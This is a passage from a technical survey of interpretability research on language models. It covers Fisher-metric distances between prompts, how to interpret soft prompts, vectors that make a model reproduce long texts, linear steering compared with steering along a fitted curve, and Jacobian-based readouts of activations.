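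| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric, average of both prompts | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fisher metric, integrated along the straight path | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Euclidean distance did badly partly because the replacements were all about equally far apart. The Fisher metric did best when it included the blends between the two prompts, which no text produces. The slope at the original message alone was a poor guide to which replacements would matter, with a correlation of 0.22 on Qwen3, practically the same as for Euclidean distance.

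The models are more sensitive at the blends than at the real prompts. Just past the midpoint, the metric was typically about 4 times its value at the two real prompts in GPT-2 and 1.6 times in Qwen3. Cavanagh and colleagues attribute this to the blends being off the manifold. But the model also switches from one word to the other in the middle of the path, which could also explain the rise, since image classifiers show a similar one near decision boundaries. Testing blends of words that lead to the same prediction would help separate the two explanations.

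### Learned embeddings

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before the ordinary input. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors until the model does a task well, while the model's weights stay fixed. Nothing keeps the vectors close to the embeddings of real tokens, so researchers have asked whether they mean something that words could express.

The obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to look up the token nearest to each of its vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the tokens nearest to a single vector had related meanings, but the sequence as a whole was hard to interpret. The nearest tokens can also be misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found soft prompts that performed within 2% of the best soft prompt even though their nearest tokens spelled out an arbitrary text, or even a description of a contradictory task.

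In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, replacing the learned vectors with their nearest tokens lost all of the soft prompt's advantage. But in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studies a model that detects objects in images from a text query, the same replacement kept most of the advantage. Those queries still contained the names of the objects, so the learned vectors had to supply less information.

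A soft prompt can have a meaning that its nearest tokens don't convey. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) got models to describe the task a soft prompt encodes, often accurately. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to write such descriptions. Used as ordinary prompts, the descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. The rest might have been lost because some of the information is hard to put into words, or because that model missed it.

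A single vector can also control a long output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025) optimized one input vector for each text until Llama 3.1 8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens of text from books and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vectors reduced the model's uncertainty by similar amounts in the two cases, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits, so the limit seems to depend on how much information the text contains rather than its length.

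In that test, the model saw the correct preceding tokens at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the few errors usually fell on the first two tokens, and that these errors derailed the text when the model had to continue from its own output. They instead lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when they could no longer get the model to reproduce it exactly. This way, one vector made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without error.

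A vector that reproduces a text does not affect the model as the text itself does. Placing the vector before a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy even when the original text was also in the prompt, and performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write its answers. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model in a brittle way rather than supplying information the model can use flexibly.

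They also found that equally good vectors for the same text can be far apart and nearly perpendicular. A natural-looking output is therefore weak evidence that the input was close to one that text produces.

### Steering in a straight line or along a curve

Linear steering moves an activation h₀ towards another activation h₁ in a straight line:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁.

If natural activations lie on a curve, the points on a straight line between two of them usually lie off it. Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where it is almost equally far from every day. Manifold steering, which follows a fitted curve, instead moves around the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday.

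Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model which day comes four days after Monday, for example, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions, and fitted a smooth curve through them. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

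They then replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was −ln Σᵢ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical and 0.35 when one gives Monday a probability of 1 and the other splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday. The table gives the total over a path. The totals are comparable only within a row, because the tasks have different numbers of answers.

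| Task | Linear steering | Along the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Linear steering strayed 2.8 times as far on average as steering along the curve. Under linear steering, the output jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from each answer to the next.

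This comparison favours the curve by construction, because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a test in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the fitted activation curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages). However, they searched only within 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, which kept the search close to natural activations.

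A network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley showed the same contrast. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the car in the decoded image was blurred or its position was ambiguous. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. This resembles the difference between blending two photographs and moving through a generative model's latent code.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned a distance between activations from how much the outputs differ, without labelling individual prompts. The resulting paths gave more natural outputs than both linear steering and the fitted curve for weekdays and months, but did worse for letters and ages. Because each task contains only a few hundred distinct facts, they treat the smooth manifold as a useful approximation and do not claim that one exists.

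### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

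They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When linear steering brought the mean to 500, the output was much too spread out. Steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation near 100.

Curved activations alone do not explain the extra spread. Only a normalization and a linear map follow the last layer, so halfway along the straight path the model roughly averages the two sets of logits. For exact normal distributions, the average of the two log-probabilities for a number v is, up to a constant,

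−½ · [(v − 300)² + (v − 700)²]/(2 · 100²) = −(v − 500)²/(2 · 100²) − 2.

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, as intended. The excess spread therefore probably arises because the model's outputs aren't exactly normal, especially for numbers far from the mean, where small errors in probability are large errors in the logits.

The model's output can also become spread out without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions became more spread out for about 300 tokens before narrowing again. Linear steering took the output outside the family with standard deviation 100, but not necessarily outside the range of outputs the model produces without steering. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only numbers, and that continuous quantities are harder to identify in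 ordinary language.

### Reading activations with derivatives

Some interpretability methods depend on how the model would respond to an unnatural state, even though they never put it in one. For example, a derivative at a natural activation describes the response to small changes in every direction, including directions in which natural activations never vary.

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is one such method. It translates an activation h from a middle layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary, to show which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce. Let J be the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the one in the middle layer, and let U be the matrix that turns a final activation into logits. The readout is

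U E[J] h,

where E[J] is the average of J over many passages of text. Mackey and colleagues split this average into tangent and normal parts:

E[J] = E[J P_T] + E[J P_N],

where P_T and P_N project onto the tangent and normal directions at each activation.

In a simplified model where activations are sums of a few perpendicular concept directions, the tangent part compares the network's average output when each concept is present with its average output when that concept is absent. It depends only on how the network responds to natural activations, so it seems the better basis for a readout.

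In practice, using only the tangent part made the readout much worse. Mackey and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on tasks where they knew which words the readout should contain, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. Those words ranked substantially lower with the tangent part alone, and much of the useful information came from the normal part.

The tangent part loses information because it partly cancels in the average. For example, if a function increases steadily anticlockwise around the unit circle, its gradient is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) and (0, −1) at the point (−1, 0), so their average is zero even though the function is equally steep at both points. Normal slopes can cancel in the same way, but in the models tested the tangent part cancelled more, increasingly so in later layers.

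Because natural activations leave the normal slopes undetermined, the readout can in principle change while the model's outputs stay the same.

Regularization and the network's limited capacity still constrain those slopes during ordinary training, so Mackey and colleagues expect the normal part to reflect how training fitted the data. The same weights process every activation, and a direction that is normal at one activation can be tangent at another, so the response to a normal change at one point may resemble the response to a tangent change elsewhere.

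Some of the apparent normal contribution may also be measurement error, because any tangent direction that the estimate misses counts as normal. Mackey and colleagues estimated tangent directions from each token's nearest neighbours in embedding space and carried them forward through the layers. This worked almost perfectly in a small network with a known structure. In a full language model, the number of tangent directions is uncertain from the start, since Robinson and colleagues found that the dimension around a token varies so much from one token to another.
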